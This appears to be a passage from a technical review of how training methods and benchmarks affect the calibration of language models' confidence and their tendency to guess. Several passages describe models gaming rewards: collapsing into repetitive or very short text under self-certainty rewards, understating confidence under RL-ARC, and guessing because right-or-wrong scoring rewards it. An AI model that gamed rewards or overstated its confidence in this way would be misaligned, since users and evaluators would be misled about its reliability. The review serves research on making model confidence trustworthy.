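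Both findings can be true, because a model can be overconfident and still be less overconfident than its counterpart, and only the second study has a comparison group. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, one reasoning model had an ECE of 0.195, which is poor, but its counterpart's was worse, at 0.297. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* does compare its models with GPT-4 before preference training, but the GPT-4 figure came from token probabilities, not stated confidence.

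The count of 33 is slightly too high. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have results that are identical to the last digit on every test, which suggests a copying error. Without one of them, the count is 27 of 30, which is still a strong result.

The researchers attribute this result to the way these models reason, by trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps, so it is not a result about RLVR. When they cut those parts out of one model's reasoning, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. When they gave an ordinary model, GLM-4, three examples of this kind of reasoning without any additional training, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

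One pair of models in the study nearly isolates the effect of RLVR. DeepSeek made R1-Distill by training Qwen2.5 32B to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Skywork then made OR1-Preview by training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning on checked answers.

| | TriviaQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 71.8 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
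| R1-Distill | 72.7 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 73.8 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0 | 0.219 | 0.759 |

Nearly all the improvement in calibration came during imitation training. The reinforcement learning that followed made ECE slightly worse and AUROC slightly better. On four sets of harder multiple-choice questions, it raised AUROC on the two without mathematics (from 0.537 to 0.593 and from 0.654 to 0.679) and lowered it on the two with mathematics (from 0.677 to 0.647 and from 0.842 to 0.824). The comparison covers only one pair of models and the differences are small, but the pattern agrees with the small declines in mathematics that Ma and colleagues found.

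The amount of reasoning also affects calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* raised the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini from low to high. On graduate-level science questions, average accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. On obscure factual questions, where more thinking adds little, accuracy barely rose and ECE increased. The increase is clearest on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. The questions are the same at each level, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions were included.

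The wording of the request for confidence can also change the result. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to choose a number. The study whose results favour reasoning models had them reason about their confidence and then choose one of ten labelled ranges, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Ma and colleagues asked only for a number between 0 and 1. Their model also skipped long reasoning, so it had less opportunity to reconsider, and reconsidering seems to help.

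### Rewarding certainty or agreement instead of correctness

RLVR needs questions with known answers. Several groups have tried to avoid this requirement by rewarding the model's own confidence, reasoning that confident answers are more often right. These methods change only the reward and still update the model with GRPO or a similar method, so they are not new learning algorithms, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes.

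*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on the small model Qwen3 1.7B. In the table, L is the number of tokens in response y, p_t is the model's distribution at token t, and U is the uniform distribution over its vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/L) · Σ_t KL(U, p_t) | Gradual loss of accuracy |
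| Majority vote | 1 if y gives the group's most common answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Low token entropy | −(1/L) · Σ_t H(p_t) | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | (1/L) · log π(y) | Repetitive text |
| Probability | π(y) | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. Repeated text has low entropy because it is easy to predict, and multiplying fewer probabilities gives a larger product.

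These rewards raise accuracy at first. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% for GRPO with checked answers. On a programming test it rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO brought no improvement. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from minimising entropy across several model families. Some of the largest gains in both papers come from models that could hardly follow the instructions before training. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, and better reasoning cannot explain all of that gain.

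*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) trains a model to minimise semantic entropy, and justifies this by the measure's record of detecting unreliable answers. But if training lowers semantic entropy on every question, a low value no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

He et al. derive the optimum for the majority-vote reward. It has the same form as in preference training, so one full round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model gives that answer 40% of the time, and β = 1. Three full rounds raise that share to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Before training, a user could have taken 40% agreement as a sign that the answer was doubtful. Afterwards, the model gives the same answer almost every time, whether or not it is right. Real training moves the model only part of the way in each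 round, but in the same direction. In the limit, the model can still word its solutions differently, but they all lead to one answer, so agreement between samples is 100% on every question.

Their experiments support this account. They trained the model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the model's answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Training on any one of six problems the model got wrong still taught it to solve two problems it had not seen. But those were the same two whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were unusually easy to correct.

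With a large training set, majority voting at first matched or beat training on checked answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found similar results with other small models. Training on self-certainty collapsed in both of the cases it describes in detail, in one after about 200 steps. Majority voting stayed stable only for a model specialised in mathematics.

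Only Zhao and colleagues appear to have measured error detection after such training. They compared the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on MATH-500 with a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is AUROC multiplied by the number of right–wrong pairs. Surprisingly, the model trained on self-certainty separated the two groups better than the one trained on checked answers, even though it was more confident overall. The two models had similar accuracy (61.2% and 63.6%), so selection is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

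The test covered only the kind of problem used in training, and the model's accuracy had not yet begun to fall. At that stage, rewarding certainty may mainly raise confidence in correct answers. The calculation for majority voting suggests that this cannot last, because confidence in the remaining errors keeps rising after confidence in the right answers has almost reached its maximum. Measuring AUROC at regular intervals until accuracy collapses would show whether confidence stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones before the collapse. None of these papers reports that measurement. In the meantime, an engineer who trains on a model's confidence should detect errors with something outside the reward, such as a separate checker or a probe fitted after training to answers marked right or wrong.

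## Rewards that train confidence along with correctness

A reward for right answers alone does not depend on a model's confidence, so several groups have added confidence to the reward. Most train the model's stated confidence, which becomes better calibrated and usually better at ranking answers. The improvement shrinks on new kinds of questions, and there is little sign that it extends to the token probabilities of the answer.

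### Rewarding correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score of that one answer. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

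p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so the best report is the true chance of being right, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

Both parts of the reward matter. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score would also make a known wrong answer score better than some uncertain ones. The average reward for a well-calibrated answer with probability p of being correct would then be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong but −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right.

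Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The ECE equals the error rate, as it would if the model claimed 100% confidence every time. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On mathematics, accuracy was almost the same (72.7% against 72.9%), while ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67.

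The reward accounts for most of this improvement. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the written analysis. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Why accuracy can still fall

Four later studies reran RLCR and compared it with training on correctness alone. On mathematics, Ma and colleagues found RLCR 3.9 points less accurate, and Fan and colleagues found it 2.4 points less accurate. Also on mathematics, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found it 1.2 points more accurate. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found losses of 0.6 points for Qwen3 8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.4 for a distilled Llama model. All four teams were promoting their own methods and may have tuned RLCR less carefully, but the losses are too common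 to dismiss.

The derivation shows which model would earn the most reward, but it doesn't show that training will reach that model. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns only 2q more than a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9, 0.2 at 0.1, and zero at 0. On hard questions, where a calibrated model should state low confidence, differences in confidence can therefore affect the reward more than differences in correctness.

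Suppose a model writes three responses to a hard question. One is right with a confidence of 0.1 and earns 0.19. The other two are wrong, with confidences of 0.1 and 0.6, and earn −0.01 and −0.36. The mean is −0.06, so the wrong response with low confidence is above average. GRPO therefore makes that entire response more probable, including its faulty reasoning. A reward for correctness alone would have made it less probable.

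Ma and colleagues instead attribute RLCR's lower accuracy to the gradient conflict discussed in the previous section, which depends on treating measured accuracy as a fixed target. Their results also suggest that some of the loss may come simply from the extra task of stating confidence, rather than from the reward. When they asked their GRPO model to state its confidence, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR's 56.5%.

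### DCPO: separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), which keeps the rewards for correctness and confidence separate. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. The part before the marker receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

For the confidence, DCPO uses the group of eight responses that GRPO already samples for each question. It mixes the group's accuracy with the result of the individual response, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

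t = λ · (group accuracy) + (1 − λ) · a

The confidence reward is −|q − t|, where q is the model's confidence and t is the target. If six of the eight responses are right and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for the right responses and 0.375 for the wrong ones.

DCPO then computes a separate advantage for each reward and masks the gradients so that tokens before the marker receive only the correctness advantage and tokens after it receive only the confidence advantage. Rewarding a low stated confidence can therefore no longer reinforce the wrong reasoning that preceded it. The separation is still incomplete because both updates change the same parameters.

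Group accuracy is a steadier target than a single result, but it is the same for right and wrong answers to a question. Using it alone raised the average ECE from 0.128 to 0.209. Using only individual results gave an ECE of 0.138 but lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%.

The confidence reward has a flaw that Ma and colleagues do not address. Their optimality proof assumes a strictly proper score, one whose average is best only when confidence equals the true probability, but the absolute difference |q − t| is not strictly proper. If a model solves a question 70% of the time and cannot tell which attempts are right, the target with λ = 0.5 is about 0.85 for 70% of attempts and 0.35 for the rest. The model minimizes its average absolute error by reporting the median, 0.85, although 0.70 would be calibrated. With squared error, the best report would be 0.70.

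Averaged over five mathematics tests, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy (60.8% against 60.4%) and beat RLCR's by 4.3 points. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model's stated confidence. RLCR's ECE was 0.139, so DCPO's main advantage over it was accuracy. DCPO's AUROC was also higher, at 0.861 against 0.782 on MATH-500 and 0.914 against 0.823 on AIME 2024. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which supports their explanation that shared rewards interfere with each other.

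Other teams have reproduced only some of these results. In Fan and colleagues' rerun on mathematics, DCPO was 4.0 points more accurate than RLCR, but its ECE of 0.217 was worse than RLCR's 0.159 and no better than GRPO's 0.199. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR (64.7% against 65.3%) but had a lower ECE (0.122 against 0.145).

### Three methods from autumn 2026

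CREDO, which Fan and colleagues propose, replaces the written number with a value read directly from the model's output. After its answer and analysis, the model reaches a slot for one of two reserved tokens, H for high confidence and L for low. If their logits are z_H and z_L, the confidence is

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

which is the probability of H when only H and L are allowed. A written confidence depends on a random draw, and in practice models use only a few values. CREDO's c has no random draw and can take any value between 0 and 1. It is also differentiable, so training can reduce the squared error (c − t)² directly, with the same kind of mixed target as DCPO. A reward can only score the numbers that the model happens to write, whereas this gradient gives the direction in which c should move.

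CREDO also gives more weight to surprising results when it trains the answer, so a right answer at a confidence of 0.2 counts for more than one at 0.9. In one training run, removing this weighting lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%.

Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT is a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can't reward a confidence value that the model never writes. If a model writes 0.30 once in a hundred responses, that value appears in only about 8% of groups of eight responses.

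To widen the range, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each training question and replaced the stated confidence in each with

target = 0.5 · (share of the 50 that were right) + 0.5 · a

For a question that the model solves 60% of the time, a right response gets a target confidence of 0.80 and a wrong one gets 0.30. The researchers then picked equal numbers of responses for each target confidence and fine-tuned the model on them. The model learned the target confidence from all the responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it did not learn to imitate mistakes.

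Fine-tuning on balanced targets temporarily worsened calibration on GSM8K, where the model was right about 94% of the time. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31 because the model stated too little confidence. RLCR training then brought ECE back to 0.03.

RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, has the model state one confidence in its reasoning, c_r, and another in its answer, c_a. It starts from the RLCR reward for c_a and subtracts a penalty:

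λ₁ · (c_a − c_r)² if the answer is right, and λ₂ · c_r² if it is wrong

The penalty discourages high confidence in an answer whose reasoning the model doubts, but it also rewards the model for understating its confidence. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns the highest average reward by reporting 0.54 for the answer and 0.32 for the reasoning. This bias can lower an overconfident model's ECE without making its confidence any better at identifying errors.

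The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on mathematics. Each cell lists the figure for training on correctness alone, then for RLCR, then for the new method. The three studies used different sets of tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| New method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 70.6 / 68.2 / 75.2 | 0.199 / 0.159 / 0.103 | 0.775 / 0.831 / 0.933 |
| CalibSFT followed by RLCR | 64.2 / 65.3 / 67.2 | 0.315 / 0.145 / 0.086 | 0.732 / 0.824 / 0.863 |
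| RL-ARC | 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1 | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.76 / 0.83 |

All three methods improved calibration and discrimination over RLCR without lowering accuracy. CalibSFT did the same for four other confidence-training methods, including DCPO, whose AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.851. RL-ARC's result depends heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5 7B, it had a respectable ECE of 0.18 on mathematics but an AUROC of only 0.60, so its confidence scores were of little use for identifying errors.

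CREDO's AUROC is the highest, but the plain GRPO model, trained only on correctness, already contained much of the same information. Fan and colleagues recomputed each baseline's confidence as the probability-weighted average of the digits it might have written. This raised plain GRPO's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864, slightly above RLCR (0.852) and DCPO (0.858) when their confidence was computed the same way. In a single run, a small classifier trained on top of the GRPO model reached 0.902, compared with 0.933 for CREDO. An engineer who already has an RLVR model might therefore get most of the benefit without repeating the reinforcement learning.

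Better calibration does not always mean fewer errors for the user. Among each model's most confident 80% of mathematics answers, 96.2% of CREDO's were right, compared with 94.1% for DCPO, 91.5% for GRPO and 91.0% for RLCR. RLCR had a better ECE and AUROC than GRPO, but its lower accuracy cancelled the advantage. Written confidence also limits the choice of threshold, since RLCR's mathematics answers allowed only 15 different cutoffs, compared with 372 for CREDO's.

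### New kinds of question

Trained confidence only partly carries over to new kinds of questions. The table lists ECE, then AUROC, on questions unlike those used in training.

| Study, training questions and test questions | Correctness alone | RLCR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.21, 0.68 | – |
| Fan and colleagues: programming, tested on mathematics | 0.335, 0.734 | 0.170, 0.815 | CREDO: 0.117, 0.855 |
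| Wang and colleagues: mathematics, tested on general reasoning and facts | 0.515, 0.642 | 0.312, 0.694 | CalibSFT and RLCR: 0.182, 0.713 |
| Lee and Lee: mathematics, tested on general reasoning and facts | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.22, 0.66 | RL-ARC: 0.17, 0.69 |

RLCR was better than training on correctness alone in every row, and each new method was better than RLCR. But the ECE of Damani and colleagues' RLCR model rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other datasets. In one test of transfer from mathematics to programming problems, DCPO's ECE was 0.330, no better than GRPO's 0.315, while CREDO's was 0.138.

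Calibration on obscure facts was far worse than these averages. On NQ-Open, the average confidence of Wang and colleagues' RLCR model exceeded its accuracy by 52 points. CalibSFT lowered the ECE on that dataset from 0.52 to 0.31, which is still poor.

Wang and colleagues also tested selective answering with a statistical guarantee. They looked for the lowest confidence threshold that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%. On the new kinds of question, no threshold met this requirement for any of the five confidence-training methods they tried, so the system had to decline every question. Starting from CalibSFT let it answer between 17% and 23% of questions, while a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%.

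A separate classifier carries over even less well. Damani and colleagues trained one to judge the answers of their RLVR mathematics model. Its AUROC was 0.78 on mathematics and 0.55 on other subjects, compared with 0.67 and 0.60 for RLCR. Lee and Lee's classifier for Qwen3 8B fell from 0.83 to 0.57. These results favour training the model's own confidence when a system will face unfamiliar questions, although that confidence ranked answers only moderately well in both studies.

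### Whether token probabilities recover

Training that repairs a model's stated confidence probably leaves the token probabilities of its answer much as they were. DCPO, like GRPO, rewards the answer's tokens only for correctness, and the reasoning before them still tends to make them probable whether or not they are right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that calibration training mainly changes how a late stage of the model turns an existing internal signal into stated confidence. If so, there is little reason to expect the answer's token probabilities to improve.

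Few direct measurements exist. Damani and colleagues measured answer probabilities for the model trained only on correctness. These probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above RLCR's stated confidence (0.69), but only 0.52 on mathematics. For the RLCR model, they tested only whether the probability of the whole output helps to choose among several responses, and weighting votes by stated confidence worked better. Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.836 for "token probability" after RLCR, but they computed this probability from the digits of the stated confidence, not from the answer.

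Training can improve token probabilities if it targets them directly. CCGSPG, which Ma and colleagues included in their comparison, adjusts GRPO's updates according to the probability of the response. Averaged over the five mathematics tests, the AUROC of that probability was 0.815, against 0.749 after ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was lower, at 57.6% against 60.4%, and ECE was still 0.230. Engineers who filter answers by token probability should therefore not assume that RLCR or DCPO has fixed the filter. They should either retest it or filter by the confidence that the method trained.

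## Current models on tests that allow "I don't know"

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, because researchers can read and change their internals. For the strongest commercial models, outsiders often have only the text. If a test permits "I don't know", an answer still serves as a report of high confidence and declining as a report of low confidence, so every wrong answer is an undetected error.

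An "I don't know" response is a crude report of confidence. A user cannot raise the threshold for answering to make the model more careful, and cannot see the answers it would have given to the questions it declined. Nobody can compute an AUROC without those answers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher on average than the one that declines.

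Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, "I don't know" may earn some credit, but possibly less than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

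p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for t = 0.9. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

Tests have long penalized wrong answers, but stating the threshold, t, in the instructions is new. When the penalty is hidden, each developer has to guess how cautious the model should be. Stating the threshold lets the same model do best at every setting by declining whenever its chance of being right is below t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by varying t and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

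The argument about scores correctly identifies an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show that this incentive causes models to guess. It explains their guessing only to the extent that developers train or select models to do well on such tests. Developers plausibly do this, and the reward in reinforcement learning on checked answers creates the same incentive.

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state confidence thresholds, including SWE-bench, which measures how well models repair software. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, agrees that unpenalised errors encourage models to attempt every question, but considers this a problem mainly for factual questions. It argues that an attempt that might not work can still be useful in programming. This seems right when running the program easily exposes a failed attempt, but much less so when the fault would go unnoticed.

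### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the same argument with two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on that model's safety and performance.

| | Declined (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 |
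| o4-mini (older) | 1 | 24 | 75 |

o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51, so a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0.

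The newer model's refusals were probably informative. If it had declined questions at random, it would have been right on about 46% of them, the same as on the questions it answered. Its accuracy when forced to answer everything would then have been about 46%, nearly twice o4-mini's, which is hard to believe of another small model. But measuring how many right answers it withheld would require a run in which it had to answer every question.

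Reasoning ability alone does not make a model decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined.

### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis' own test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 open-ended questions once, without tools, on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Let C be the share of questions that the model answers correctly and W the share that it answers wrongly. The remaining questions are those it declines or answers only in part. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, gives three figures:

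accuracy = C

hallucination rate = W / (1 − C)

net score = 100 · (C − W)

The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. It is easy to mistake for the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model with 58% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 11% answers 0.11 × 42, or about 5, of every 100 questions wrongly, so about 7% of its answers are wrong.

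The hallucination rate can also rise when a model makes no additional errors. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the same 10 errors are out of 30 questions, and the rate rises to 33%. This is a form of the selection effect, so the number of wrong answers per 100 questions is safer to compare.

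A low rate also doesn't require knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small must fail to answer most of the questions correctly, so it can have reached 1% only if it almost never gave a wrong answer in those cases.

The net score takes off a point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, an average over nine tests, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If h is the hallucination rate and there are no partial answers, one more answer raises a model's index only if its chance of being right is above

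1 / (3 − 2C − h)

This threshold is about 0.58 for the model with 58% accuracy and an 11% rate, and 0.83 at 65% accuracy and a 50% rate. The index therefore does discourage guessing, but its threshold depends on the model's own results, so nobody could follow Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state it in the instructions.

### Scores from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Among these recent results, only Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher rate, which was calculated from its other scores. The article gives GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy only as a rank, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table covers four other models, two from Anthropic and two from Google. The Google figures and the rate for Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The accuracy of Opus 5.5,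 the rate for Fable 5.1 and the last two columns were calculated using the definitions above.

| | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 69 | 46 | 22 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 50 | 48 | 17 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 54 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 46 | 2 | 4 |

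The more accurate models in the table also guess more. This is partly because some guesses are right, so a model that rarely declines to answer gets a higher accuracy than an equally knowledgeable one that often declines. Per 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 12 or 13 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful wrong answers are.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rank implies that it is more accurate than Opus 5.5. Its 59% rate is a share of only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Since its accuracy is at least 65%, it gives at most 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is high but much less alarming than 59% sounds.

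### Whether accuracy and guessing rise together

The pattern is less consistent across each developer's successive models than in the table above. The next table lists the two versions of the test separately, and its last column again follows from the definitions.

| | Version | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 59 → 63 | 92 → 51 | 38 → 19 |
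| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 56 → 50 | 88 → 15 | 39 → 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon → Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 48 → 58 | 4 → 11 | 2 → 5 |

The change from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is the clearest counterexample to a fixed tradeoff. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose by 4 points while the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, which halved the number of wrong answers.

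*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's older model, guessed 88% of the time when it did not know the answer. Artificial Analysis later listed its accuracy as 56%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the newer model gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 31 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Accuracy and guessing then both rose from Argon to Carbon, which gave 10 more right answers and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones.

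They probably also rose together from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rates on version 1.1 are 50% and 59%. Even so, the newer model may make about as many errors as the older one. If accuracy rose from 63% to 68%, for example, wrong answers per 100 questions would go from 18.5 to 18.9.

The least favourable comparison is also the least certain. On version 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 65% accuracy and Fable 5.1 scored 67%. Fable 5.1's net score implies a hallucination rate of about 73%, while a comment on Hacker News gives Fable 5's rate as 48%. If that second-hand figure is right, the newer model gave 2 more right answers per 100 questions and about 7 more wrong ones.

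A model's rate can depend a good deal on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% on version 1 and 4% on version 1.1, though its accuracy changed only from 50% to 48%. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Net scores fell by only 2 points on average, but removing faulty questions can substantially change the rate of a model that makes very few errors.

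### Guessing and internal confidence

Nobody can attribute any of these changes to a single intervention, because successive commercial models may differ in size, data, fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and instructions all at once. Some of the Claude entries are also labeled "fallback", which means a second model may have answered some of the questions.

A model with a high hallucination rate can also have an excellent error signal. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100% if it makes any errors, even if its token probabilities rank every right answer above every wrong one. Conversely, a model that could answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but declines half of the 100 at random would give 35 right and 15 wrong answers, for a rate of 15/65, or 23%. That is far lower than Opus 5.5's 50%, even though the model's refusals carry no information about which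 answers would have been wrong.

The difference arises because whether a model declines depends on both its confidence and how much confidence it needs before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues showed in their steering experiment that an engineer can shift both, and so change how often a model declines, without giving it new knowledge.

In a small example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A test like AA-Omniscience would count each one as a hallucination. But a user who compared the answers could have seen that the model was uncertain, because all three differed, giving a semantic entropy of log 3, the highest possible for three samples.

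The same may be true of the models that guess most on AA-Omniscience. To match Gemini 4 Carbon, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5 would have to withhold 12 or 13 of its 17 wrong answers per 100 questions while withholding no more than about 7 of its 65 right ones. With a good enough confidence score, the system could do this without any change to the model. Testing this would require a confidence score for each of Opus 5.5's answers and a record of whether each answer was right.

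## Measuring accuracy and confidence together

No single familiar measure shows both whether an intervention leaves users better off and whether it makes the model's confidence less informative, even when an engineer has a confidence score for every answer before and after the intervention and knows which answers were right. Users can be better off with less informative confidence, because higher accuracy can make up for errors being harder to detect from the confidence scores.

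### Why the usual numbers mislead

ECE can improve just because accuracy rises, as in the earlier example of a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.98. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that the same can happen to the Brier score. If a model has accuracy a and gives every answer the same confidence c, then

Brier = c² + a(1 − 2c)

If a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17, although its confidence is no more informative. In 40 comparisons between real models, Yang and colleagues found that larger increases in accuracy from one model to the other tended to go with larger decreases in expected calibration error (a correlation of −0.67).

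Recalibration can also improve ECE without changing the ranking of answers by confidence. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the stated confidence of Ministral 3 8B on science questions. ECE fell from 58.1% to 0.3%, while AUROC stayed at 0.695.

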